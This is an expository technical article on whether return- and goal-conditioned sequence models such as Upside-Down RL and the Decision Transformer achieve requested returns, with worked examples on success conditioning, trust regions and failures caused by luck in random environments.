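# Do return-conditioned and goal-conditioned sequence models achieve the target they are given?

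## Training a model to act on a stated return or goal

Return-conditioned and goal-conditioned sequence models are machine-learning methods for choosing actions. A developer takes recordings of past behaviour, labels each one with the score it earned or the place it reached, and trains a neural network to predict the recorded actions from the situation and the label. At run time the user supplies a label, such as a score of 3,600 or a spot in a maze, and the network outputs the actions that usually went with such a label in the data. The training is ordinary supervised learning and avoids most of the machinery of reinforcement learning. The basic procedure doesn't test whether the network achieves the requested score or reaches the requested place, so it does not guarantee either result.

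### Some reinforcement learning

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the *state* of its environment (such as the joint angles of a robot or a frame of a video game), takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *trajectory* is the record of states, actions and rewards from one episode. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, and the *return-to-go* at a given step is the part of that sum still to come. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

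In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed dataset of trajectories and cannot try out actions in the environment. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data is called the *behaviour policy*. It may have been an expert, a partly trained agent or a policy that chose actions at random.

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) uses a deterministic environment with four states. From s0, action a1 leads to s1 with a reward of 2, and action a2 leads to s2 with a reward of 1. From s1, the only action, a3, leads to s3 with a reward of −1. Episodes end in s2 or s3, so both paths from s0 give a return of 1.

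A value-based method such as Q-learning would handle this by working backwards. It learns a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Here Q(s1, a3) is −1, so Q(s0, a1) is 2 + (−1) = 1, which ties with Q(s0, a2). The policy then takes whichever action has the highest value. Passing estimates back from each state to the one before is called *dynamic programming*, and it is easy with four states. On a large problem, a neural network replaces the table of values, and the training target for each estimate is partly another estimate from the same network. Training this way on data from a different policy is often unstable, and textbooks call the combination the "deadly triad". Offline training adds another problem, because the network may overrate an action that never occurs in the data. The policy will then pick that action, and no new experience will correct the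 error. Offline value-based methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) are therefore designed to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

### Labels from hindsight

The supervised alternative needs correct answers to train on, and it gets them by looking back. Take the trajectory from s0 through s1 to s3. Nobody has to know what the agent was after. In retrospect, a1 in s0 was a way to get 2 in one step and also a way to get 1 in two steps, and a3 in s1 was a way to get −1 in one step. With the other route added, Srivastava and colleagues obtain this table:

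| State | Return that followed | Steps it took | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 |

*Hindsight relabelling* means labelling a trajectory with the outcome it reached, whether or not anyone intended it. The outcome can be a return or a state. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) observe that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of how to reach its own final state. They credit the idea to Kaelbling's 1993 work and to hindsight experience replay (2017), but those methods used the relabelled data for value-based learning, whereas Ghosh and colleagues train the model to imitate the actions. Every pair of an earlier and a later step gives one training example, and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, counts roughly half a million from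 a single run of 1,000 steps.

The quality of the labels depends on how predictable the environment is. Srivastava and colleagues concede that where chance plays a part, a relabelled trajectory shows a way that *can* fulfil the command, but not necessarily the best way or even a reliable one.

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, write the training objective in a form that covers the whole family:

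$$\max_\theta \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\omega \mid \tau_{t:H})}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)\right]$$

Here τ is a trajectory in the dataset D, ω is an outcome drawn from what happened in that trajectory after step t, and π_θ is the network. Training raises the probability of the recorded action, given the state and the outcome. If ω is a return, the network is a *return-conditioned policy*; if ω is a state that the agent later reached, it is a *goal-conditioned policy*. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, many implementations instead minimise the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions. No term in the objective favours a high return or compares a requested outcome with an achieved one. With enough data, the network's action probabilities approach the frequencies with which the behaviour policy took each action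 among trajectories that share the state and the outcome.

Problems can arise even in the toy table. Suppose the label is always the return to the end of the episode, and the table has no column for the number of steps. Then two actions match "s0, return 1", and the network learns a probability for each. No action matches "s0, return 2", because no whole episode from s0 earns 2. The network will still produce an output for that request, but the output will depend on how the network generalises.

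### From Upside-Down RL to RvS

Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 that "in general, there is no way" to turn reinforcement learning entirely into supervised learning (quoted by Srivastava and colleagues). A reward shows how good the learner's action was, but not which action would have been best. Hindsight labels avoid this problem by changing the task from finding the best action to finding the action that goes with a given outcome.

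Four papers took this approach in December 2019. Schmidhuber proposed Upside-Down RL, which takes rewards as inputs instead of predicting them as standard methods do. The inputs are commands such as "get so much reward within so much time". He also proposed a switch that changes a command to mean "more than this much", trained by labelling trajectories with a half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward they had earned. Most later work dropped the switch, so a target means an exact amount rather than a minimum. Srivastava and colleagues developed the working algorithm and tested it on four standard tasks. It matched or beat established methods on three and learned markedly more slowly on the fourth, a simulated double pendulum.

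Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently developed nearly the same algorithm in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. In their version of the principle, a mediocre trajectory is perfect supervision for a policy that aims to be mediocre. They found that conditioning on the *advantage* of an action (how much better it turned out than a learned estimate for that state) worked better than conditioning on the plain return, but acknowledged that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time. Ghosh and colleagues applied the same approach to goals and called it goal-conditioned supervised learning. In all four papers, the agent alternates between training and collecting new trajectories with its current policy.

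Both groups that experimented with returns had trouble with the target input. When Srivastava's team gave the network the target as an extra input alongside the state, results were so inconsistent that they could hardly find workable settings. They switched to designs in which the target multiplies the network's internal signals. Kumar and colleagues also used multiplication, explaining that it ensures the target affects the network's output.

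The Decision Transformer, which trains entirely offline, followed in 2021 and made the approach popular. Later that year, Emmons and colleagues concluded that very little of its success came from the transformer. They coined the name RvS, for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, and used a plain feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and the target appended to the state. They tested it on twelve locomotion datasets from D4RL, the standard offline benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Their network averaged 54.7, against 57.0 for the Decision Transformer and 63.0 for CQL. Imitating the whole dataset without a target averaged 39.6. Emmons and colleagues attributed the simple network's success to careful tuning of its size and regularisation. But those averages measure performance when the experimenter picks the most favourable target, so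 they do not show whether appending the target is enough to make the network use it across its range.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treat a trajectory the way a language model treats a sentence. They write each time step as three tokens, in this order:

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T$$

where R̂_t is the return-to-go at step t. The order matters. A transformer of the GPT type lets each position draw only on the positions before it, so when the model predicts a_t from the token for s_t, it has the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier history in view, but not the answer. A separate linear layer for each kind of token turns the raw numbers into vectors of equal length, and a learned vector for the time step goes on top. The loss counts only errors in the actions. Predicting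 states or returns as well brought no improvement.

The model sees the last K time steps, or 3K tokens. K is 20 for most of the locomotion tasks, 30 for most Atari games, and 50 for Pong. When Chen and colleagues cut K to 1 on the Atari game Breakout, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They guess that the recent past lets the transformer identify which of the policies in the data it is continuing. If so, the history carries some of the same information as the return token, and the two can conflict.

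At run time the sequence has to come from somewhere, and a simple loop builds it. Say the user asks for a return of 10. The program feeds in 10 and the starting state, and the model outputs an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward of, say, 3. The program subtracts the reward, appends 7 as the next return-to-go along with the new state, and asks for the next action, until the episode ends. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, give the rule as

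$$\hat{R}_t = R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} r_{t'}$$

If the return-to-go is zero after the last reward is subtracted, the model has hit the target exactly. A positive value means the model fell short of the target, and a negative value means it exceeded it.

In training, the network receives a return-to-go equal to the sum of the rewards that followed, but at run time it receives a requested return in the same format, which may not be achievable from the current state. Subtracting each reward from the request can also make it unachievable, because subtracting a negative reward raises the return-to-go. On LunarLander, a task of landing a small spacecraft, Srivastava and colleagues saw the equivalent loop in their own method drift to returns that were unachievable from any state. They capped the request at an estimate of the best achievable return.

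### The shortest-path example

Chen and colleagues first illustrate the method with the task of finding the shortest route to a goal node in a fixed random graph of 20 nodes. Each step before reaching the goal gives a reward of −1, so the return-to-go from a node is minus the number of steps still needed, and a higher return means a shorter path. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no deliberate attempts to reach the goal.

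Trained on these walks, the model generated paths of near-optimal length. Often it only had to reproduce a route from the data, since 1,000 walks on 20 nodes are likely to include the best route from a given start. But 15.8% of the generated paths did not appear in the data, and the model had assembled them from pieces of different walks.

The example is weaker evidence about following a target than it looks, because the experimenters didn't give the model a target. The model predicted its own return-to-go at each node, and the experimenters weighted those predictions to favour short paths. They gave a path of k steps a weight proportional to (11 − k)^10, multiplied by the probability that the model assigned to that return. Before that multiplication, a three-step path has nearly four times the weight of a four-step path. Including the model's probability keeps the chosen return realistic,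 because a return that the model rates as nearly impossible from the current node gets almost no weight. Chen and colleagues state that their other experiments don't use this method. In those, the experimenter sets the target, which is an expert-level return for most locomotion tasks and, for the Atari games, either about the best return in the data or about five times that.

### Three questions in one

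In the abstract of *Decision Transformer*, Chen and colleagues claim both that the model "simply outputs the optimal actions" and that it can generate actions that "achieve the desired return". In the body of the paper, they add that desired and observed returns are highly correlated on every task and match almost perfectly on some, including HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Yang and Zhang (2026) dispute this in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, singling out HalfCheetah as the task where the Decision Transformer variants they tested hardly respond to the target at all.

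Part of the disagreement arises because "Does the model pursue its target?" can mean at least three things. *Target alignment* is how close the achieved return or outcome comes to the target. *Optimality* is how close the policy comes to the best expected return the environment allows. *Target sensitivity* is how much the behaviour changes when only the target changes. Srivastava and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2019, writing that success in traditional reinforcement learning means optimal expected returns, while success in Upside-Down RL means correctly following a large variety of commands. They left open how to connect the two.

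A policy can score highly without being sensitive to a target. *Filtered behaviour cloning*, which imitates only the highest-return trajectories, has no target input, yet in the comparison by Emmons and colleagues it averaged 56.2 on the locomotion datasets, close to the Decision Transformer's 57.0. Yang and Zhang describe a similar problem in a group of methods that do take a target but add a learned Q-function to the transformer and train the policy to choose actions with higher Q-values. These methods reach competitive peak scores, but their policies favour high-value actions whether the requested return is high or low. Benchmark tables don't show this because they normally report, for each task, an average over several runs that all use the same high target.

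A model can also be sensitive to its target without being aligned with it. One D4RL dataset for Walker, another simulated pair of legs, is half expert behaviour and half behaviour from a policy about a third as good. On this dataset, Emmons and colleagues asked their model for a score of 100 and got 70, then asked for 110 and got 105. The target clearly made a difference, and 105 is a high score, but the model fell 30 points short when asked for 100. A high correlation between requested and obtained returns, such as the 0.98 that Srivastava and colleagues report for a LunarLander agent, is likewise evidence of sensitivity more than of alignment, because a model that always achieved exactly half of the requested return would have a correlation of 1.

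Some users don't want the highest possible return. Tanaka and colleagues give the example of computer opponents in video games, which should give a beginner a fair match. If a developer sets a target of 30 on a scale where experts reach 100, and the model scores 30, alignment is perfect because the return matches the target, even though the policy is far from optimal. Their other examples include animation. If the reward is forward speed, a low target should produce walking and a high target should produce running.

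The three properties constrain each other. A model that is well aligned at two different targets must be sensitive, since it has to behave differently to earn different returns. Alignment at a single target proves little, because a model that always earns 70 regardless of its input is perfectly aligned when the user asks for 70. With goals, alignment and optimality coincide. Ghosh and colleagues define the reward as 1 for being at the requested goal when the episode ends and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is the one most likely to end the episode at that goal. Their definition ignores speed, so a safe detour is better than a risky short cut.

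Papers measure alignment in different ways. Tanaka and colleagues use the expected absolute gap between the target and each episode's return, while Yang and Zhang's theoretical bound compares the target with the average return over many episodes. The two measures agree when every episode has the same return. But if the target is 50 and a policy earns 0 in half its episodes and 100 in the other half, its average return matches the target even though every episode misses it by 50.

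## What conditioning on an outcome computes

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a return-conditioned policy matches the action frequencies among past trajectories that share the state and the target. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write this policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

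where β is the behaviour policy, s the state, a an action and g the target.

The first factor, β(a | s), is how often the behaviour policy took the action in that state, regardless of the outcome. P_β(g | s, a) is the probability of earning g after that action if the behaviour policy also chooses all later actions. The denominator, P_β(g | s), is the probability of earning g from that state, averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. It is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

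The fraction is above 1 for an action that makes the target more likely than it usually is from that state, and below 1 for one that makes it less likely. So the conditioned policy is the behaviour policy with its action probabilities reweighted. The formula does not take a maximum over Q-values to find the best action, as Q-learning does. An action that the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. Because the behaviour policy also makes the later choices, a strong opening move in chess gains little weight if the players in the data usually wasted the advantage.

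However, if only one action can lead to the target, the fraction is zero for all the others, so the conditioned policy always takes that action, even if it is very rare in the data. In the four-state example above, conditioning in s0 on a return of 2 within one step leaves only a1.

Similar formulas apply to other kinds of target. When returns vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probability densities instead and calls the result an "importance-weighted behavior policy". For goals, *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that the reweighting factor is proportional to a Q-value, which is the chance of reaching the goal after the action, with later arrivals counting for less.

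### A good action that is rare in the data

Take a task with a single decision between two actions. The good action succeeds 80% of the time and the other action 20%, but the behaviour policy chooses the good action only 10% of the time. In 1,000 trajectories, the expected counts are:

| | Times chosen | Successes | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 100 | 80 | 30.8% |
| Other action | 900 | 180 | 69.2% |
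| Both | 1,000 | 260 | 100% |

The last column shows the policy conditioned on success. This policy chooses the good action 30.8% of the time, about three times as often as the behaviour policy, so its success rate is 0.308 × 80% + 0.692 × 20% = 38.5%. The behaviour policy succeeded 26% of the time, and always choosing the good action would give 80%. Conditioning therefore closes a little under a quarter of the gap between those two rates, although the data contain ample evidence about which action is better.

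In the data, the odds of the good action against the other are 1 to 9. Success is four times as likely after the good action, so conditioning on success raises the odds to 4 to 9, and the conditioned policy chooses the good action about 31% of the time. For the policy to choose it more than half the time, the good action would have to be more than nine times as likely to succeed as the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a family of cases in which the good action's higher success rate exactly offsets its rarity in the data. In one of them, the good action makes up 10% of the choices in the data and succeeds 90% of the time, while the other action succeeds 10% of the time, so the conditioned policy chooses each action half the time.

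If success counts as a return of 1 and failure as 0, a user who asks for 1 gets 0.385 on average. A user who asks for 0 gets a policy that chooses the good action 2.7% of the time (20 in 740) and succeeds 21.6% of the time. The policy responds to its target, but it matches neither request well and is far from optimal. A larger network or more data of the same kind would not help, because these figures already assume a perfect learner.

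The change in an action's probability can also be used to assign credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) divides the action's ordinary probability by its probability given the return, subtracts the quotient from 1, and treats the result as the action's contribution to that return. For a success in this example, the good action gets 1 − 0.1/0.308 = 0.675 and the other action gets −0.3.

### Success conditioning as a trust-region problem

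*Success conditioning* means imitating the actions from trajectories that ended in a defined success. Before 2026, accounts of what it optimises were partial. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues derived their reward-conditioned policies as an approximate solution to a constrained search for the highest return, which limits how far the distribution of trajectories may move from the data. In their derivation, the improvement comes from shifting the requested returns upwards, and the network only imitates the actions that went with each return. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves an exact result for the conditioning step itself.

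His theorem concerns *trust-region* methods, which improve a policy by a limited step. They rate a candidate policy by the *advantage* of its actions, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits. Q(s, a) is the probability of success if the behaviour policy continues after action a in state s, and V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions. A very different policy would visit other states and make the rating unreliable, so these methods limit how much the candidate may differ from the behaviour policy. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, lets the user set the limit.

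Russo proves that the success-conditioned policy is an exact solution to

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^{+}(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\beta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \sum_s d^{+}(s)\, I(s)$$

where d(s) is the average number of visits to state s in a trajectory and d⁺(s) is the average number in a successful trajectory. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the new policy is from the old one in a given state:

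$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \beta(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)^2$$

For each action, it squares the relative change in probability and weights the result by how common the action was. An action that goes from 1% to 2% has a relative change of 1, as does an action that goes from 40% to 80%.

I(s) is the *action-influence*, the squared coefficient of variation of the success probability Q(s, a) across the behaviour policy's actions. It equals the variance of Q(s, a) when the behaviour policy picks the action, divided by V(s)², where V(s) is the mean. It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action in that state or if all its actions succeed equally often. The action-influence in the data determines the limit, so the user does not choose it.

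Russo also proves that three quantities are equal at every state: the expected advantage of the conditioned policy's next action divided by V(s), the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, and the action-influence. The proof is short. Dividing Bayes' formula by the behaviour probability and subtracting 1 gives

$$\frac{\pi_{+}(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

where π₊ is the success-conditioned policy. The relative change in an action's probability equals its relative advantage, and all three quantities reduce to the average of (A/V)² over the behaviour policy's actions. The same equation explains the optimality result. Among all changes of a given total size, those in proportion to A/V raise the expected advantage most, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and success conditioning makes exactly such a change.

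In the example with two actions, V is 0.26. The advantage is 0.54 for the good action and −0.06 for the other. The standard deviation of the success probability is 0.18.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Relative one-step advantage | (0.3077 × 0.54 − 0.6923 × 0.06) / 0.26 | 0.479 |
| Chi-squared policy change | 0.1 × 2.077² + 0.9 × 0.231² | 0.479 |
| Action-influence | (0.18 / 0.26)² | 0.479 |

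With only one decision to make, the one-step advantage is the whole improvement, and 38.5% is indeed 47.9% more than 26%.

Russo's example shows how small the improvement can be. A gambler chooses with equal probability between two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Given a win, the probabilities that it came from each machine are also 0.495 and 0.505, so the new policy chooses them with those probabilities. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to 0.505. The action-influence is 0.0001. Brun and Sun (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that selecting the action with the highest expected reward solves a one-step problem like this immediately.

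The gain is small because the difference between the machines' payout probabilities is small relative to their average. If the machines paid out with probability 0.005 and 0.015, they would still be one percentage point apart, but three in four wins would come from the better machine. Conditioning would then close half of the gap.

The identity also suggests a way to check a trained model for improvement without running new trials and scoring the results. A developer can compute the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies by querying both at the states in the successful trajectories. Russo leaves open how well this works in realistic training. A badly trained network can also move far from the behaviour policy, and in that case the divergence is not evidence of improvement.

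### Rare good actions and rare mistakes

Since no success probability exceeds 1, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V(s). If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, conditioning can at most double an action's probability. A very rare action therefore stays rare unless success is also rare. The next table keeps the success rates of 80% and 20% and varies how often the data contain the good action.

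| Good action in the data | Good action after conditioning | Success in the data | Success after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 26% | 38.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 20.6% | 22.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 20.1% | 20.2% |

In the trust-region problem, the cause is that the chi-squared divergence divides by β(a). Moving all probability onto an action with share q gives a divergence of 1/q − 1. In the 10% case the divergence is 9, which exceeds the limit of 0.479.

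Russo compares this with limits based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure that uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. For a fixed limit, the highest probability a policy can give to an action of original probability δ shrinks like √δ under chi-squared, but only like 1/log(1/δ) under KL, as δ falls. With a limit of 1, an action that the behaviour policy takes once in 10,000 times can reach a probability of at most about 1% under chi-squared and about 16% under KL.

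Dropping an action adds comparatively little to the chi-squared divergence. The action's relative change is −1, so it adds only its old probability to the total. TRPO uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new, which becomes infinite if the new policy drops any action that the old one took.

This makes success conditioning much better at removing mistakes than at promoting rare good actions. Suppose a task has 500 steps, and the behaviour policy has a 0.1% chance of choosing a fatal action at each one. If it succeeds whenever it avoids fatal actions, it succeeds 61% of the time. No successful trajectory contains a fatal action, so the conditioned policy never takes one and succeeds every time. The action-influence at each step is only about 0.001, but its effect accumulates over 500 steps. In the 10% example, by contrast, the conditioned policy fails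 more often than not.

The size of the step is also adjustable. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, raise the success factor to a power w:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\,P_\beta(\text{success} \mid s, a)^w$$

Ordinary conditioning is the case w = 1. In the 10% example, w = 2 raises the share of the good action to 64% and the success rate to 58.4%, and w = 3 raises them to 87.7% and 72.6%. Frans and colleagues prove that such policies are at least as good as the behaviour policy for a broad class of factors that increase with the advantage. They train one network both with and without the label, and at run time they amplify the difference the label makes to the network's output. On goal-reaching tasks, this sometimes doubled the success rate of plain goal-conditioned imitation. Raising w helps only up to a point,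 because it takes the policy further from the data, and in their experiments performance eventually broke down.

### What the guarantee covers

Success conditioning with a perfect learner never lowers the success rate. Russo proves that from every state s, the conditioned policy's probability of success is at least 1 + I(s) times the behaviour policy's. The reason is that taking one action from the conditioned policy and then returning to the behaviour policy is at least as good as following the behaviour policy throughout. This holds in every state, so using the conditioned policy for later actions as well cannot undo the gain. Brun and Sun extend the result to tasks with rewards along the way, using an update that weights each action by its expected return.

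The guarantee also follows from a lower bound in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a paper on language models that follows a framework by Qin and Springenberg. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio of a trajectory's new probability to its old one gives a lower bound on the new policy's success rate, and imitating the successful trajectories maximises that bound. At the old policy, every ratio is 1 and the bound equals the old success rate, so the new policy's success rate is at least as high. Unlike Russo's identity, this argument doesn't give the size of the gain at each step.

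Both arguments assume that the program samples its actions from the conditioned probabilities. Many evaluations, including those by Kumar and colleagues, instead use one fixed action per state. In the 10% example, a program that always takes the most probable action would choose the worse action every time and succeed 20% of the time, less often than the behaviour policy.

Real networks also learn from finite data and fit it imperfectly. Russo shows that if a network's prediction loss over successful trajectories exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from that of the exact conditioned policy by at most √(MΔ/2). M, as used in his proof, is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the conditioned policy visits a state and how often the successful trajectories did. It equals 1 in deterministic environments such as text generation, where each chosen token is just appended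 to the text. It can be larger in random environments, because successful trajectories depend partly on luck that a policy can't reproduce.

The smaller the gain, the smaller the excess loss must be for the bound to guarantee any improvement over the behaviour policy. In the 10% example, an excess loss below about 0.03 is enough. With the two slot machines, it would have to be below five billionths. With a larger excess loss, the network may still do at least as well as the behaviour policy, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

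Eysenbach and colleagues consider a goal-conditioned agent that collects data while pursuing assigned goals. Hindsight relabelling discards the assigned goals, so β in the formula becomes an average of the agent's policies for all its goals. Conditioning is guaranteed to improve on that average, but the resulting policy can still do worse than the one the agent already had for the requested goal.

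Suppose going left reaches goal L 70% of the time and goal R otherwise, and going right does the reverse. An agent that always takes the better action for its assigned goal reaches that goal 70% of the time. If both goals are equally common, the agent goes left in half of the pooled data. A policy trained on these data and conditioned on reaching L then goes left 70% of the time, so it reaches L with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. In Eysenbach and colleagues' own example, the loss was about 13% of the original return. The problem arises when different goals need different actions in the same states. If the agent visits separate states for each goal, pooling the data changes nothing.

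Finally, the guarantee applies only to the label that defines success. For tasks with graded returns, Russo constructs a faithful label by scaling returns to between 0 and 1 and marking each trajectory as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The success rate then equals the average scaled return, so conditioning on these labels cannot lower the average return.

The Decision Transformer labels success differently. If a user asks for a return of 90, success means earning exactly 90, or more than 90 in versions that use a threshold. For whole-number returns and a state that includes the rewards so far, the theorem implies that a perfect learner is at least as likely as the behaviour policy to earn exactly 90. Its average return can still be lower than the behaviour policy's if most of the trajectories that earned 90 did so through a lucky gamble.

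## Luck in random environments

A trajectory can reach a target through good actions or through luck. The label is the same either way, so training treats both kinds of trajectory as equally good demonstrations. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, where the same actions from the same start always give the same result. In a random environment, a model that copies the actions of a lucky trajectory can get a different result and miss the target.

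*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a single-decision gambling task. The task has three actions, which appear equally often in the data. The safe action always gives a return of 1. The first gamble gives a return of 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The second gamble never gives a return of exactly 1.

Suppose the data hold 600 trials, 200 for each action. The safe action accounts for 200 trials with a reward of 1, and the first gamble for another 100. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 learns from these 300 trials, so it takes the gamble a third of the time. In those 300 trials the gamble never loses, because the 100 losing trials carry other labels. In the real environment it loses as often as before, and the policy averages

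$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

although an action that always pays 1 is available. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

The policy earns exactly 1 in 83% of episodes, compared with 50% for the behaviour policy. The guarantee for success conditioning implies this increase. But in the other 17% of episodes, the policy loses 6 on average.

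Asking for a higher return can lower the average return a model achieves. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between an action that always returns 10 and a gamble that returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A user who wants a high score might ask for 100, the best return in the data. Only the gamble earned 100, so the model always gambles and averages 1. Q-learning would compare the two averages, 1 and 10, and choose the safe action.

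Goal-conditioned models have the same weakness. FrozenLake is a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery grid. In the version Yang and colleagues use, the agent moves in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side or the other. If p is 0.6 and the behaviour policy picks directions at random, then of the moves that end in the cell to the right, 60% were attempts to go right, 20% up and 20% down. A model conditioned on reaching that cell imitates these attempts in those proportions and gets there 44% of the time, whereas always aiming right would succeed 60% of the time.

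Paster and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't show up in the usual benchmarks, because the D4RL locomotion tasks and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. Driving a car and holding a conversation are not deterministic, since other people's choices and facts the agent can't observe act as chance from its point of view.

### Targets that do not depend on luck

Paster and colleagues call a target z *consistently achievable* if the expected distance between the target and the outcome is zero when the policy is conditioned on z. Since a distance is never negative, the policy has to hit the target in every episode. They assume unlimited data, a perfect learner and a policy that takes the whole history of the episode into account. For any target that occurs in the data, they prove that it is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

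$$P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z)$$

where I(τ) is whatever the label records about the trajectory τ. The left side is the probability of the next state given everything so far. The right side is the same probability among the trajectories labelled z. The two are equal if the label gives no help in predicting how the environment responded to the agent's actions.

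A reward of 1 fails this test in the gambling task because the first gamble wins half the time overall but every time among trajectories labelled 1. In a deterministic environment, every label passes because the history and action already determine the next state.

The proof in one direction is that, if the equality holds, running the conditioned policy in the real environment produces trajectories with the same probabilities as the trajectories labelled z in the data, all of which reached z. In the other direction, if the policy reaches z in every episode, all its trajectories are labelled z, so knowing the label adds no information about how the environment responds.

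An earlier version of the theorem required the label to be uninformative given only the latest state and action, not the whole history. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and Paster and colleagues corrected the theory. Paster and colleagues also report that policies without memory still worked well in their experiments.

Most labels in common use fail the condition in a random environment because returns and final states usually depend partly on chance. A label meets the condition if it records only what the agent did, such as which action it took in the gambling task. A developer can then calculate the average return for each label and let the user ask for an average. The target is now an average return, and the policy is aligned with it on average but not in each episode. For example, a user who asks for −2.5 gets the first gamble, whose return averages −2.5 but is 1 in half of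 all episodes.

### Nearly deterministic environments

The condition of Paster and colleagues is all or nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues instead bound the shortfall when the environment is slightly random. Episodes have H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and f(s) is the return that the user requests from state s onwards. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- *Return coverage*: from every starting state s₁, the behaviour policy earns exactly the requested return f(s₁) with probability at least α.
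- *Near determinism*: every action in every state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
- *Consistency*: the request falls by each reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next state. The Decision Transformer's subtraction rule does exactly this.

With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the conditioned policy π_f then satisfies

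$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

The left side is the average target minus the policy's average return J(π_f). The right side contains H twice because an unusual event can happen at any of H steps and can lower the return by at most H.

The term 1/α appears because events that are rare in the data as a whole may be common among the trajectories that earned the target. If one trajectory in 100 had a lucky break and one in 50 earned the target, half of the trajectories that the model imitates may have earned it through luck.

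The bound is informative only when ε is very small. For 10-step episodes with a highest possible return of 10 and a target reached in one trajectory out of ten, an ε of 0.0001 limits the shortfall to 0.12. An ε of 0.01 gives a limit of 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return.

In a deterministic environment, ε and the right side are both 0, so the policy achieves any target that has nonzero probability in the data from every starting state. If the user requests the best achievable return from each starting state, the policy is also optimal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that the user must know this best return in advance, whereas dynamic programming finds it from the data.

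Three one-step examples show what a little randomness does. The table uses ε = 0.01.

| Actions in the data | Target | Average return | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, which pays 1 with probability 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A safe action that always pays 0.99 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 1%, each chosen half the time | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The same two actions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
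| A good action that pays 1 with probability 99%, chosen 1% of the time, and a bad action that pays 1 with probability 1%, chosen 99% of the time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| The same two actions | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

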